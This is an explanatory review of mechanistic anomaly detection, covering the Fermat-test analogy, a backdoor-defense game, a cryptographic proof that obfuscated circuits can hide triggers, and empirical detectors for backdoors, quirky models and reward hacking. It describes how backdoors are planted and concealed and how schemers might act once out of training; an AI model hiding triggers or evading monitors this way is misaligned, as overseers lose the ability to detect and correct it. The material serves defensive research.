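The Fermat test is a quick check for primes. To test a number n, we pick a random a smaller than n, compute a^n, and divide by n. If the remainder is a, then n passes. Primes always pass, and most other numbers soon fail. For n = 15 and a = 2, for example, 2^15 is 32,768, which leaves a remainder of 8 instead of 2.

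A few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. A number n passes for every a exactly when it has no repeated prime factor and p − 1 divides n − 1 for each of its prime factors p. (Christiano's post omits the condition on repeated factors, which excludes numbers such as 9.) A prime n meets both conditions trivially, because its only prime factor is itself. The smallest Carmichael number, 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, meets them by coincidence, because 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560.

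The number 561 passes the test even though it equals 3 × 11 × 17. By Fermat's little theorem, a^(p−1) leaves a remainder of 1 on division by a prime p, unless p divides a. Since 560 is a multiple of 2, 10 and 16, a^560 leaves a remainder of 1 on division by any of 3, 11 and 17 that does not divide a, so a^561 leaves the same remainder as a. If one of these primes does divide a, then a^561 and a both leave a remainder of 0 on division by it. So a^561 − a is divisible by 3, 11 and 17, and therefore by 561.

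The regularity "n passes the Fermat test for every a" therefore has two disjoint mechanisms. Below 10,000 there are 1,229 primes and 7 Carmichael numbers, so primes account for 99.4% of the passes and Carmichael numbers for 0.6%. Someone who had seen a few hundred numbers pass might reasonably conclude that the test detects primes.

The Fermat test's mistake is harmless until someone uses the test to search. No prime above 3 has digits that add up to a multiple of 3, because any such number is divisible by 3. But a search for one that relied on the Fermat test would return 561, a composite number that passes the test. Similarly, an AI that searched for plans with good predicted sensor readings could find one that tampers with the sensors.

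One commenter objected that the problem is a lack of ability or data, because a network that never saw a Carmichael number in training can't be expected to recognise one. Christiano replied that the network correctly predicts that Carmichael numbers will pass the Fermat test, because it runs that test itself. A search over many candidates can therefore find them, even though nothing in the network distinguishes them from primes.

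### The Miller–Rabin test

Mathematicians do have a way to separate the two mechanisms. The Miller–Rabin test also looks at smaller powers of a, obtained by halving the exponent n − 1 for as long as it stays even. For n = 561 and a = 2, the remainders are:

| Power of 2 | Remainder on division by 561 |
|---|---|
| 2^35 | 263 |
| 2^70 | 166 |
| 2^140 | 67 |
| 2^280 | 1 |
| 2^560 | 1 |

Each remainder is the square of the one above it, reduced by multiples of 561. So 67 is a square root of 1, because 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1. If x² leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n, then n divides (x − 1)(x + 1). A prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors, so if n is prime, the only square roots of 1 are 1 and −1 (which here would be 560). Since 67 is neither 1 nor 560, 561 can't be prime. The calculation also gives the factors of 561, since 66 shares the factor 33 with it and 68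 shares the factor 17.

For any odd composite number, at least three quarters of the possible values of a show in this way that it is composite. The chance that ten random values all fail to do so is therefore less than one in a million.

The primality example still counts against the conjecture, though it isn't a counterexample, because knowing the Fermat test doesn't give you the Miller–Rabin test. A program can compute 2^561 by repeated squaring in a way that passes through 2^35, 2^70, 2^140 and 2^280. The last two are 67 and 1 modulo 561, so a researcher could read those values off the Fermat test's own intermediate results. But the researcher would need number theory to know that a 1 preceded by 67 is significant. People had the Fermat test long before they had a good way to exclude Carmichael numbers, which Christiano dates to the 1970s.

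He would like to find an automatic way to turn the weaker test into a stronger one. Ideally, the instructions for the change would be shorter than the Fermat test, perhaps no more than "randomise these parts". He found this most plausible for a randomised version of the AKS test, which replaces the number a with a + X, where X is a variable. If n is prime, expanding (a + X)^n and dropping multiples of n leaves only a + X^n. For 561, other terms survive. With a = 1, for example, the coefficient of X³ is 187 × 280 × 559, which isn't divisible by 3, so it isn't a multiple of 561.

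Even a short description of the change wouldn't settle the question, because gradient descent, the usual procedure for adjusting a network's weights, might still find one test more easily than the other. Christiano chose the primality example because it looked the most hopeless, and said success there would make him meaningfully more optimistic about the whole conjecture.

### Existing and being findable

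Joe Benton, commenting on the post, pointed out that "we can distinguish the mechanisms" can mean two things:

- **A discriminator exists.** Some efficient program takes an input and determines which mechanism the model uses on it.
- **We can construct the discriminator from the model.** Some efficient procedure takes the model itself and produces such a program.

There is a test that tells primes from Carmichael numbers, but nobody knows a general procedure that would have produced it from the Fermat test. Assigning responsibility in a new model requires such a procedure, because nobody will have spent centuries on the theory of a trained network.

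Christiano replied that the second claim can't be literally true, because someone could scramble a circuit until no efficient procedure could extract anything useful from it. But whoever scrambled it could have kept the original, so finding the unscrambled version is no harder than finding the scrambled one. He therefore proposed a weaker claim, in which the procedure may also receive a hint, provided that the hint is no harder to learn than the model was. If gradient descent can find the model, it should be able to find the hint too.

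He still cared most about whether a discriminator always exists. If one doesn't exist, no hint can help, and understanding why one always exists would probably suggest how to construct it. In an earlier post for ARC, he expected this kind of argument to extend to finding explanations too.

### A game with hidden triggers

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a version of the problem precise enough for proofs. A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on a secret trigger and normally almost everywhere else. The planted change produces the output on the trigger, and the usual computation produces it on other inputs. Recognising a trigger is therefore a case of recognising which mechanism produced the output.

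They define a game for a class of functions whose outputs are 0 or 1:

1. An attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from the class. It must differ from f on x* but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability 1/2, and has to decide which.

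The defender can examine the function's full description. A class is efficiently defendable if an efficient defender can win with probability as close to 1 as we like for small enough ε.

The trigger x* has to be random, and the attacker must choose f before seeing it. An attacker who knew x* in advance could choose an f that outputs 1 only on x* and an f* that outputs 1 only on some other random input. Whether given f or f*, the defender would see a function that outputs 1 on a single random input, together with an input that almost never matches it, so no strategy could do better than random guessing.

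The game supplies a specific input because judging a model without one can be infeasible. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues had shown in 2022 how to plant a backdoor that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient inspection of the model alone can detect.

### Which functions allow a defence

If the defender has unlimited time, the answer depends on the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. For neural networks, it is roughly comparable to the number of parameters. The defender almost always wins if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. To do so, the defender runs the suspect function on random inputs, learns a new function from the results, and compares the two on the given input. The sample will probably miss the few inputs where f and f* differ, so the new function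 approximates f. Repeating this and taking a majority vote removes most of the remaining errors. With a VC dimension of 100 and ε of one in a million, the proof gives a win rate of at least 99.85%.

This strategy takes exponential time in general. Christiano and colleagues found that the answer for efficient defenders varies:

| Class of functions | Efficiently defendable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
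| Classes that an efficient program can learn from random examples | Yes | The learn-and-compare strategy is then fast |
| Some artificial classes of random functions | Yes, though no efficient program can learn them | Any two functions differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no valid f* |
| Decision trees of moderate size, with uniformly random inputs | Yes | A trigger almost always ends unusually deep in the tree |
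| Circuits of moderate size | No, under cryptographic assumptions | The attacker can scramble the circuit |
| Circuits of moderate size with few layers | Open question in the paper | Under another cryptographic assumption, no efficient program can learn them |

The defence for decision trees is the closest to attribution by mechanism. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. Suppose f reaches its leaf for x* after j checks and f* after k. Every input with the same values for those bits reaches the same two leaves, so f and f* disagree on at least 1 in 2^(j+k) of all inputs. If they disagree on at most ε = 1 in 2^40 of inputs, j + k must be at least 40, so at least one of the leaves is 20 or more checks deep. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one random input in a thousand reaches a leaf that deep. The defender can therefore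 flag every input that does. This misses a trigger only if f already had a deep leaf there, which is equally unlikely for a random trigger.

The defender runs the tree only on the given input and looks at how it arrived at the output. Christiano and colleagues call such defences mechanistic and consider finding more examples an important goal. An obvious extension to functions written as formulas is to flag any input that sends an unusual combination of values into some gate, but Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this check. The original formula takes n bits and outputs 1 if the last two are both 1. The altered version also outputs 1 if all bits except the last are 1, so the two disagree on a single input. Written in the straightforward way, the altered formula contains a part that is 1 for only one in 2^(n−1) random inputs. But Read wrote it so that every gate receives every combination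 of values on at least one in eight random inputs.

This is an example of the problem of several valid divisions. The formula can be written with an obviously rare mechanism, or in an equivalent form where no gate has a rare event. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defender might rewrite the formula first, but they have no general method for this.

### How a circuit can hide its trigger

The negative result for circuits relies on two tools from cryptography. A pseudorandom function has a secret key, and its outputs look random to anyone without the key. An indistinguishability obfuscator scrambles a circuit without changing what it computes. If two circuits have the same behaviour and one of them is obfuscated, no efficient program can tell which one it was.

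The attacker's f is an obfuscated pseudorandom function. To build f*, the attacker "punctures" the key at x*. The punctured key still gives the right output everywhere else but reveals nothing useful about the output at x*. The new circuit uses this key for all other inputs and, at x*, returns a stored value that is the opposite of the original output. The attacker then obfuscates this circuit.

Suppose an intermediate circuit stores the correct value at x*. It behaves exactly like f, so no efficient defender can tell the two apart after scrambling. This circuit differs from f* only in the stored bit, and someone with only the punctured key can't efficiently distinguish the correct bit from a random one. An efficient defender therefore does hardly better than chance, although a defender with unlimited time would win almost every game.

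The theorem shows that nobody can, in general, efficiently construct a discriminator from the scrambled circuit, as Christiano had conceded to Benton. A discriminator still exists for each particular f*, since a tiny program that compares the input with x* would do. The theorem doesn't refute Christiano's weaker claim, because the attacker who built f* has the key, and a defender with the original key could easily detect the trigger.

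### Would ordinary training hide a mechanism?

No attacker designs the weights of an ordinary network. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* calls it rather unlikely that training would produce anything as precise as a scrambled, punctured pseudorandom function. But a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense, and most networks are already hard for people to understand.

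*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) addresses the objection that gradient descent is not a cryptographer, and hypothesises that standard safety training can play the attacker's role. This would explain how hidden mechanisms might arise without anyone planning them. It wouldn't make them undetectable in the cryptographic sense, because training that defeats one detector may leave others working.

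There is also some evidence that networks are easier to interpret than they look. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire now estimates that about 70% of the neurons in a random sample of 500 from GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of the model's neurons. He attributes much of the apparent opacity to poor tools. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind cautions that this doesn't guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron that looks harmless could have a different role in combination with others.

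The positive results don't transfer easily to trained networks either. In the game, the trigger is random, and the learn-and-compare strategy works because its samples probably don't include the trigger. A schemer would instead be triggered by evidence that it is no longer in training. Training a new model from scratch might also produce another schemer, for the same reasons as the first. Mechanistic defences are more promising here, because a defender could look for the computation the model uses to conclude that it is being trained.

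### Watching the training process

If finished weights could hide their structure, one response is to observe training. ARC's account of the backdoor results proposed a variant of the game in which the defender can also see the attacker's computations, as a stand-in for observing training. In the 2026 overview from ARC, Winer treats observing training as necessary for detectors that must withstand an adversary. He notes that most cryptographers believe indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, and that if it is, analysing the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case.

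ARC would pass each piece of structure it records during training to the program that estimates the network's behaviour. For example, if the network learns that certain positions in the board game Go call for a certain kind of move, the estimator would receive the same rule. Winer thinks it would be infeasible to recover all such facts from the finished model but probably possible to collect them during training. He agrees that it is "very loosely correct" to describe this as training a second model that is inherently honest.

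Recording the process may be equivalent to finding a short description of the network. AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, is fully determined by the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed. That description is short, but computing the network from it takes enormous computation, so ARC is considering a series of longer descriptions that each take less time to run. Winer says that ARC doesn't fully understand the connection between recording the process and finding a short description.

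Watching training should help most with structure that formed during training and later became hard to see. It is less clear that it would help with the Fermat test. A network that learned this test might never contain anything like the Miller–Rabin test, so even a perfect record of its training might not give us a way to tell 561 from a prime.

### If the conjecture is false

If no efficient discriminator exists for a pair of mechanisms, no practical attribution method can separate them on single instances. Any fast method that reliably gave the two mechanisms different scores, whether based on ablation, Shapley values or anything else, could itself be used as a discriminator. The scores might still correctly describe how the network's parts affect the output, but they could not be used to tell which mechanism was responsible.

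If two mechanisms were impossible to tell apart, an observer could only assign each one its average share as a probability, because under Bayes' rule, evidence that is equally likely under both leaves their probabilities unchanged. For numbers below 10,000, someone with only the Fermat test would have to assign a 99.4% probability to "prime" both for 563, which is prime, and for 561, which is a Carmichael number. These probabilities would be accurate over many instances, but no one could use them to identify a Carmichael number.

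If no efficient discriminator exists, Christiano notes, then even perfect labels for every training example couldn't produce an efficient program that recognises the mechanism. Understanding the network better in other respects wouldn't help either. If a discriminator exists but nobody can construct it from the model, researchers could still find it using labels, training records or a new mathematical idea.

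A single undetectable pair would refute the general conjecture but would not affect attribution in most networks. Christiano finds it very hard to believe that a model's prediction of human faces on camera could relate to real people as the Fermat test relates to primes. He suggests that being prime may be more like a raw fact with little internal structure, whereas a model that predicts a physical scene in detail may need a mechanical understanding of it that distinguishes the two cases. Researchers could look for this understanding in real models, for instance by monitoring how hard it is for a model to answer questions about the situation it is predicting.

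## How well do current detectors recognise which mechanism was at work?

To test a detector, researchers need instances whose mechanism they already know, but such instances are rare in ordinary networks. Saynova and colleagues, for example, had to judge from names and phrasing whether a model was recalling a fact or following a heuristic. Many researchers therefore plant a second mechanism, most often a backdoor, so that the presence of its trigger indicates which behaviour to expect on each instance.

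Erik Jenner's *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* describes the usual set-up, which consists of a model, a set of trusted inputs on which its behaviour counts as normal, and a set of untrusted inputs that the detector has to sort into normal and anomalous. The detector's designer may see the untrusted inputs in advance but doesn't know which are anomalous. Researchers usually report the result as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous instance gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

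### One model, two rules

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions by one of two rules. The model should answer correctly when the prompt mentions a character like Alice, and use a fixed but unreliable method when it mentions a character like Bob. In the addition task, Bob raises the first digit of every sum by one, so his answer to 12 + 14 is 36. In other tasks his method often gives the right answer, so a detector can't just look for mistakes.

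An earlier version of the test used only the names Alice and Bob. According to EleutherAI's *mad research update*, a simple detector averaged an AUROC of 0.95 on that version, but the detector could have succeeded just by noticing the name. Johnston and colleagues therefore used sixteen names of each kind. The trusted inputs were easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, and the test inputs were hard questions with twelve other names of each kind. A good detector had to accept Alice's rule on harder questions with unfamiliar names and reject Bob's. The extra names made detection harder on most tasks.

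Each detector combined a set of features with a scoring rule. Some used the model's activations, or sparse autoencoder features computed from them. Others used estimates of how much ablating each attention head would change the difference between the "Yes" and "No" logits. This is a form of component attribution, so these detectors measured how unusual the division of credit among the heads was.

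The simplest scoring rule is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the average trusted point, relative to how much the trusted points vary in that direction. If the trusted points have standard deviations of 10 and 1 along two uncorrelated directions, a point 10 units from the average along the wide direction has a distance of 1, while a point 5 units from it along the narrow direction has a distance of 5. Another rule, the local outlier factor, compares how isolated a point is with how isolated its neighbours are.

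The best detector fitted only to trusted inputs averaged 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. Detectors also fitted to the unlabelled test inputs reached 0.94 and 0.79. EleutherAI suggests the test inputs help because Bob has a single unusual method, so the test set contains many examples of the same anomaly. The advantage might disappear if every anomaly were of a new type.

On Mistral, the detector that averaged 0.94 still scored 0.93 on questions where Alice's and Bob's rules give the same answer, so it did not depend on wrong answers. However, scores varied widely between tasks. The table gives AUROCs for detectors trained only on trusted inputs.

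| Task | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best detector | Llama, average detector | Llama, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five arithmetic tasks | 0.86–0.96 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.89–0.97 | 1.00 |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
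| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

No detector worked across all models and tasks. For city populations, detectors did well on Mistral but no better than guessing on Llama, although Llama had learned both rules. Some of the other low scores come from problems with the model or the data. Llama never properly learned Bob's rule for hemispheres or science questions, and perhaps not for the sentence task either (the paper is inconsistent about this). The correct answer was also "true" for over 99% of the easy science questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones, so a detector that learned what normal processing looks like from the easy questions had hardly seen the model answer "false" normally.

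Different detectors mostly succeeded and failed together. Across tasks and layers, the scores of the two activation-based rules above had a correlation of 0.97, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The correlation between activation-based and attribution-based detectors was only 0.60, but simply combining the two kinds did not improve the results.

Johnston and colleagues also measured how far apart the two rules lie in the activations:

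separation = (distance between the average Alice and Bob activations)² / total variance.

No detector did well when the measured shift in the model's average activations was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. These detectors therefore work when the switch of rules clearly shifts those averages, but a second mechanism may not cause such a shift. Johnston and colleagues conclude that the detectors may be useful where the stakes are low, but warn that their test tasks are artificial and that performance on real tasks could drop to chance.

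### Changing the weights slightly

Training can make a planted mechanism look normal to detectors that rely on activations. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) therefore adapts influence functions, which estimate how much a training example affects a model's behaviour on another input. It applies this form of data attribution to a small trusted set instead of the training data, and treats an output as anomalous if no trusted example helps to explain it.

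The method has four steps:

1. Change the trained weights slightly at random, a thousand times or more. A pull towards the original weights and towards low loss on some of the trusted examples keeps the model working.
2. For each version of the weights, record the loss on every other trusted example and on the new instance. The loss measures how unlikely the changed model finds the answer that the original model gave, so nobody has to know the correct answer.
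3. For each trusted example, calculate the correlation between its losses and those of the new instance.
4. Average these correlations. A low average marks an anomaly.

In symbols, with z for a trusted example, x for the new instance and w for the changed weights,

score(x) = average over z of Corr_w[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x; w)].

A model with two weights shows why this can work. Let the logit lead of "yes" be w_1 a + w_2 b, where a is the signal from the normal mechanism, b is the signal from a planted one, and both weights are 1. On trusted examples, a = 1 and b = 0. If we add small independent random amounts of the same typical size to w_1 and w_2, a new input scores a/√(a² + b²).

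| Signal a | Signal b | What produced "yes" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Normal mechanism | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | Planted mechanism | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | Both equally | 0.71 |
| 1 | 3 | Both, mostly the planted one | 0.32 |

The method depends on the two mechanisms using different weights. A network that ran the Fermat test would use the same weights for the prime 563 and the Carmichael number 561. The losses on the two numbers should move together, and both would get a high score.

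### Sharp and flat directions

Keenan and colleagues argue that planted mechanisms tend to use different weights. A small change to the weights quickly raises the loss on trusted examples if it is along a sharp direction, but hardly affects it along a flat one. A planted mechanism has to leave normal performance intact, so training should put it mostly in flat directions.

For small changes, the covariance behind the score is approximately

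Cov[ℓ(z), ℓ(x)] ≈ Σ_i g_i(z) g_i(x) / (βλ_i + γ).

Here g_i is the slope of the loss along direction i, λ_i measures how sharp that direction is, and β and γ are settings that control how far the random changes go. If the loss on z depends only on sharp directions and the loss on x depends only on flat ones, every product has a factor of 0, so the covariance is 0.

Detection can still work when mechanisms overlap somewhat, as real ones do. Let R be the overlap of normal instances with the trusted examples, divided by the overlap of anomalous instances with them. The random changes go furthest along flat directions, so the losses of anomalous instances vary more, which lowers their correlations. Let A be the factor by which this variation is larger for anomalous instances than for normal ones. Assuming slopes never have opposite signs, detection works when R² × A is greater than 1.

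Keenan and colleagues checked the argument on a small image classifier with about 12,500 weights. The 208 sharpest directions accounted for 90% of the squared slope for normal images, while it took 1,605 directions to account for the same share for images with the planted trigger. But R² × A was 1.15, not far above the threshold. The derivation also assumes that no direction is completely flat, which is false for real networks, so they present it as geometric intuition.

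### How the method performed

Most of the tests used image classifiers with backdoors, covering seven types of backdoor and four datasets. Keenan and colleagues scored each defence by its Defense Effectiveness Rating:

rating = (drop in the backdoor's success rate − drop in normal accuracy + 1) / 2.

Functional attribution had an average rating of 0.93 and the next best method 0.83, on a scale where a defence that does nothing scores 0.5. These ratings mean that functional attribution reduced the backdoor's success rate by 86 percentage points more than it reduced accuracy, compared with 67 for the next best method. The 0.93 comes from the best of three ways of combining the correlations, but the other two, at 0.89 and 0.91, also beat 0.83. The rating rose to 0.97 when the detector could compare all the test images with one another.

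These ratings are somewhat optimistic because Keenan and colleagues chose the alarm threshold that gave each detector its best rating, which a real defender couldn't do without labels. In these tests, 5% of the training images carried the trigger. When only 0.1% did, functional attribution scored 0.63 and the strongest competitor 0.59.

For language models, they compared the method with four activation-based detectors. The ranges cover different stages of training.

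| Condition for the planted behaviour | Model | AUROC, best activation-based detector | AUROC, functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase in the prompt | Gemma 2 2B | 0.83–0.97 | 1.00 |
| Fixed phrase in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.83–0.98 | 0.99 |
| Fact that the model has to infer from the prompt | Gemma 2 2B | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Fixed phrase, with training to look normal | Gemma 2 2B | 0.91 | 1.00 |

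All these planted behaviours produce the same fixed sentence, which is unlike any normal answer, so anyone who read the output could have spotted it. The image tests are harder because the backdoor makes the classifier report a class that ordinary images also belong to. Another test used the addition task with Alice and Bob, where both rules lead to "True" or "False". The AUROC was 1.0 with only Alice's examples as the trusted set, but the test used just two names, its questions were no harder than the training ones, and the detector could compare all the test instances. Johnston and colleagues also reached 1.00 on addition, so the result doesn't show that the method would succeed on the tasks where theirs failed.

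The method is also slow, taking about 26 seconds per instance for Llama 3.1 8B and about 12 seconds for Gemma 2 2B, compared with about 0.1 seconds for activation-based detectors. Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to check instances that a faster detector has already flagged.

### Telling several anomalies apart

The correlation between two instances can also measure how similarly the model processes them. Keenan and colleagues planted two behaviours with different triggers in one language model, then mapped the instances using 1 − correlation as the distance between each pair. The normal instances and the two planted behaviours formed three separate groups. On a similar map for an image classifier with a backdoor, images from an unfamiliar dataset and images altered to fool the classifier formed their own groups.

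This comes closer to identifying a mechanism than a single anomaly score does, because instances with the same unusual mechanism end up together without anyone labelling them. The evidence is preliminary, and the groups on the map may partly reflect differences in the sentences that the two planted behaviours produced.

An experiment with imperfect trusted sets offers firmer evidence. The AUROC of one version of the method dropped from 0.997 to 0.878 when 5% of the trusted images contained the backdoor's own trigger, but stayed at 0.997 when 5% contained a different trigger. A bad example in the trusted set therefore weakens detection only of the mechanism it uses. Christiano's rule addresses this danger with its upper bound on the share of bad mechanisms.

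Some anomaly scores are less sensitive to errors in the trusted set. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a detector for failed runs of AI agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps. With 30% of the trusted set contaminated, a score based on the model's internal signals kept an AUROC near 0.84, while a score based on the text fell from 0.86 to 0.75. But a run can fail without an unusual mechanism, so these results don't directly measure how well a detector recognises mechanisms.

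### What a flag establishes

A flag means that the model did not process an instance the way it processed the trusted examples. How often flags are correct depends on how common anomalies are, which does not affect AUROC. Suppose a detector for wording has an AUROC of 0.98 on the question-answering model, where 3.4% of "yes" outputs came from wording. If its scores for wording instances and for other instances are normally distributed with equal variance, and we accept false alarms on 5% of the other instances, it catches about 90% of the wording instances. Out of a thousand "yes" outputs, it would correctly flag about 30 and wrongly flag about 48. If only one output in a thousand came from wording, there would be more than 50 false alarms for each correct flag.

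A correct flag does not show which mechanism was at work or how much it contributed. Barez and colleagues argue similarly that when a probe flags deceptive reasoning, researchers still have to intervene in the model to rule out a false alarm, and then analyse its mechanisms to find out why it deceived.

Comparing a new instance with a trusted set for each mechanism does not necessarily show how much each mechanism contributed. In the small model with signals a and b, an input with a = 1 and b = 3 has a correlation of 0.32 with the normal set and 0.95 with the planted one. The higher correlation correctly identifies the planted mechanism as the larger contributor, but the mechanisms' shares of the lead in logits are 25% and 75%. The correlations can't be read as shares because they sum to 1.27, and their squares, which do sum to 1, are 0.1 and 0.9.

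A detector may also respond to a part of the model that checks for a condition, whether or not the planted behaviour follows. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, fine-tuned a clean model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on about ten thousand ordinary prompts, then looked for prompts where the two models still differed. One suspect model changed its behaviour only if the user sounded obsessed with a series of novels, yet neutral prompts about the novels still scored 6 standard deviations above ordinary prompts. That helps an auditor search for the trigger, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know whether the planted mechanism had produced a particular answer.

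### How natural are planted mechanisms?

Mechanisms that researchers plant in a model may be easier to detect than those that arise on their own. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as believing a false fact or hiding a particular word, and reported that this training changes the activations in ways that are easy to read. A detector that appears to recognise a planted mechanism might instead be responding to these traces of fine-tuning.

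*How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes ways to measure how unnatural a model organism is, meaning a model that researchers have deliberately given a flaw in order to study it. In one test, a classifier tries to tell the modified model's written reasoning from the original's. If the organism were perfectly natural, the classifier would be right 50% of the time, the same as guessing. In another, the changes in the model's activations should not reveal the topic of the fine-tuning. Passing both tests would remove obvious clues, but the mechanism would still be one that someone had deliberately put there.

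*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trained a detector on models fine-tuned with either no examples of reward hacking or only such examples, then tested it on models whose training data contained between 5% and 90% such examples. This is a fair test of whether the detector generalises to other mixtures, but all the reward hacking still came from fine-tuning, so it doesn't test whether the detector can recognise which mechanism was at work.

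Jenner also points out that developers train a backdoored model to perform the bad behaviour, whereas the schemers that worry many researchers might perform it for the first time after training. He suggests testing detectors on pairs of mechanisms that a model has learned in ordinary training, which he calls natural mechanism distinction. He warns that every test with a known right answer might be a poor substitute for realistic cases, and that this might be hard to check.

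The argument about flat directions also fits planted mechanisms best, because a backdoor added to a finished model must leave the model's other behaviour unchanged. Mechanisms that develop together in ordinary training can share neurons, as the heuristics for arithmetic do. A mechanism that shares most of its weights with normal processing would be hard to detect by changing the weights.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested both backdoors they had planted and behaviours they had not planted, which allows a rough comparison. In eight models with backdoors, prompts containing the trigger scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary prompts. They also tested two released models for censorship, and prompts on politically sensitive topics scored 5.0 for Qwen2.5 and 0.9 for DeepSeek. The comparison can't show whether the developers installed the censorship deliberately, and models often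 differ in what they refuse anyway. The researchers acknowledge that their own backdoors may be easier to find than behaviours that emerge naturally.

Another test without a planted mechanism uses images altered to fool a classifier, which exploit weaknesses the classifier acquired in normal training. Keenan and colleagues detected such images in a clean classifier with AUROCs from 0.88 to 0.98, depending on how the images had been altered. In EleutherAI's experiments, an activation-based detector reached about 0.8 on a standard classifier and did no better than chance on one built to resist such images. In both cases the researchers knew which images had been altered, but not which mechanism had produced each answer.
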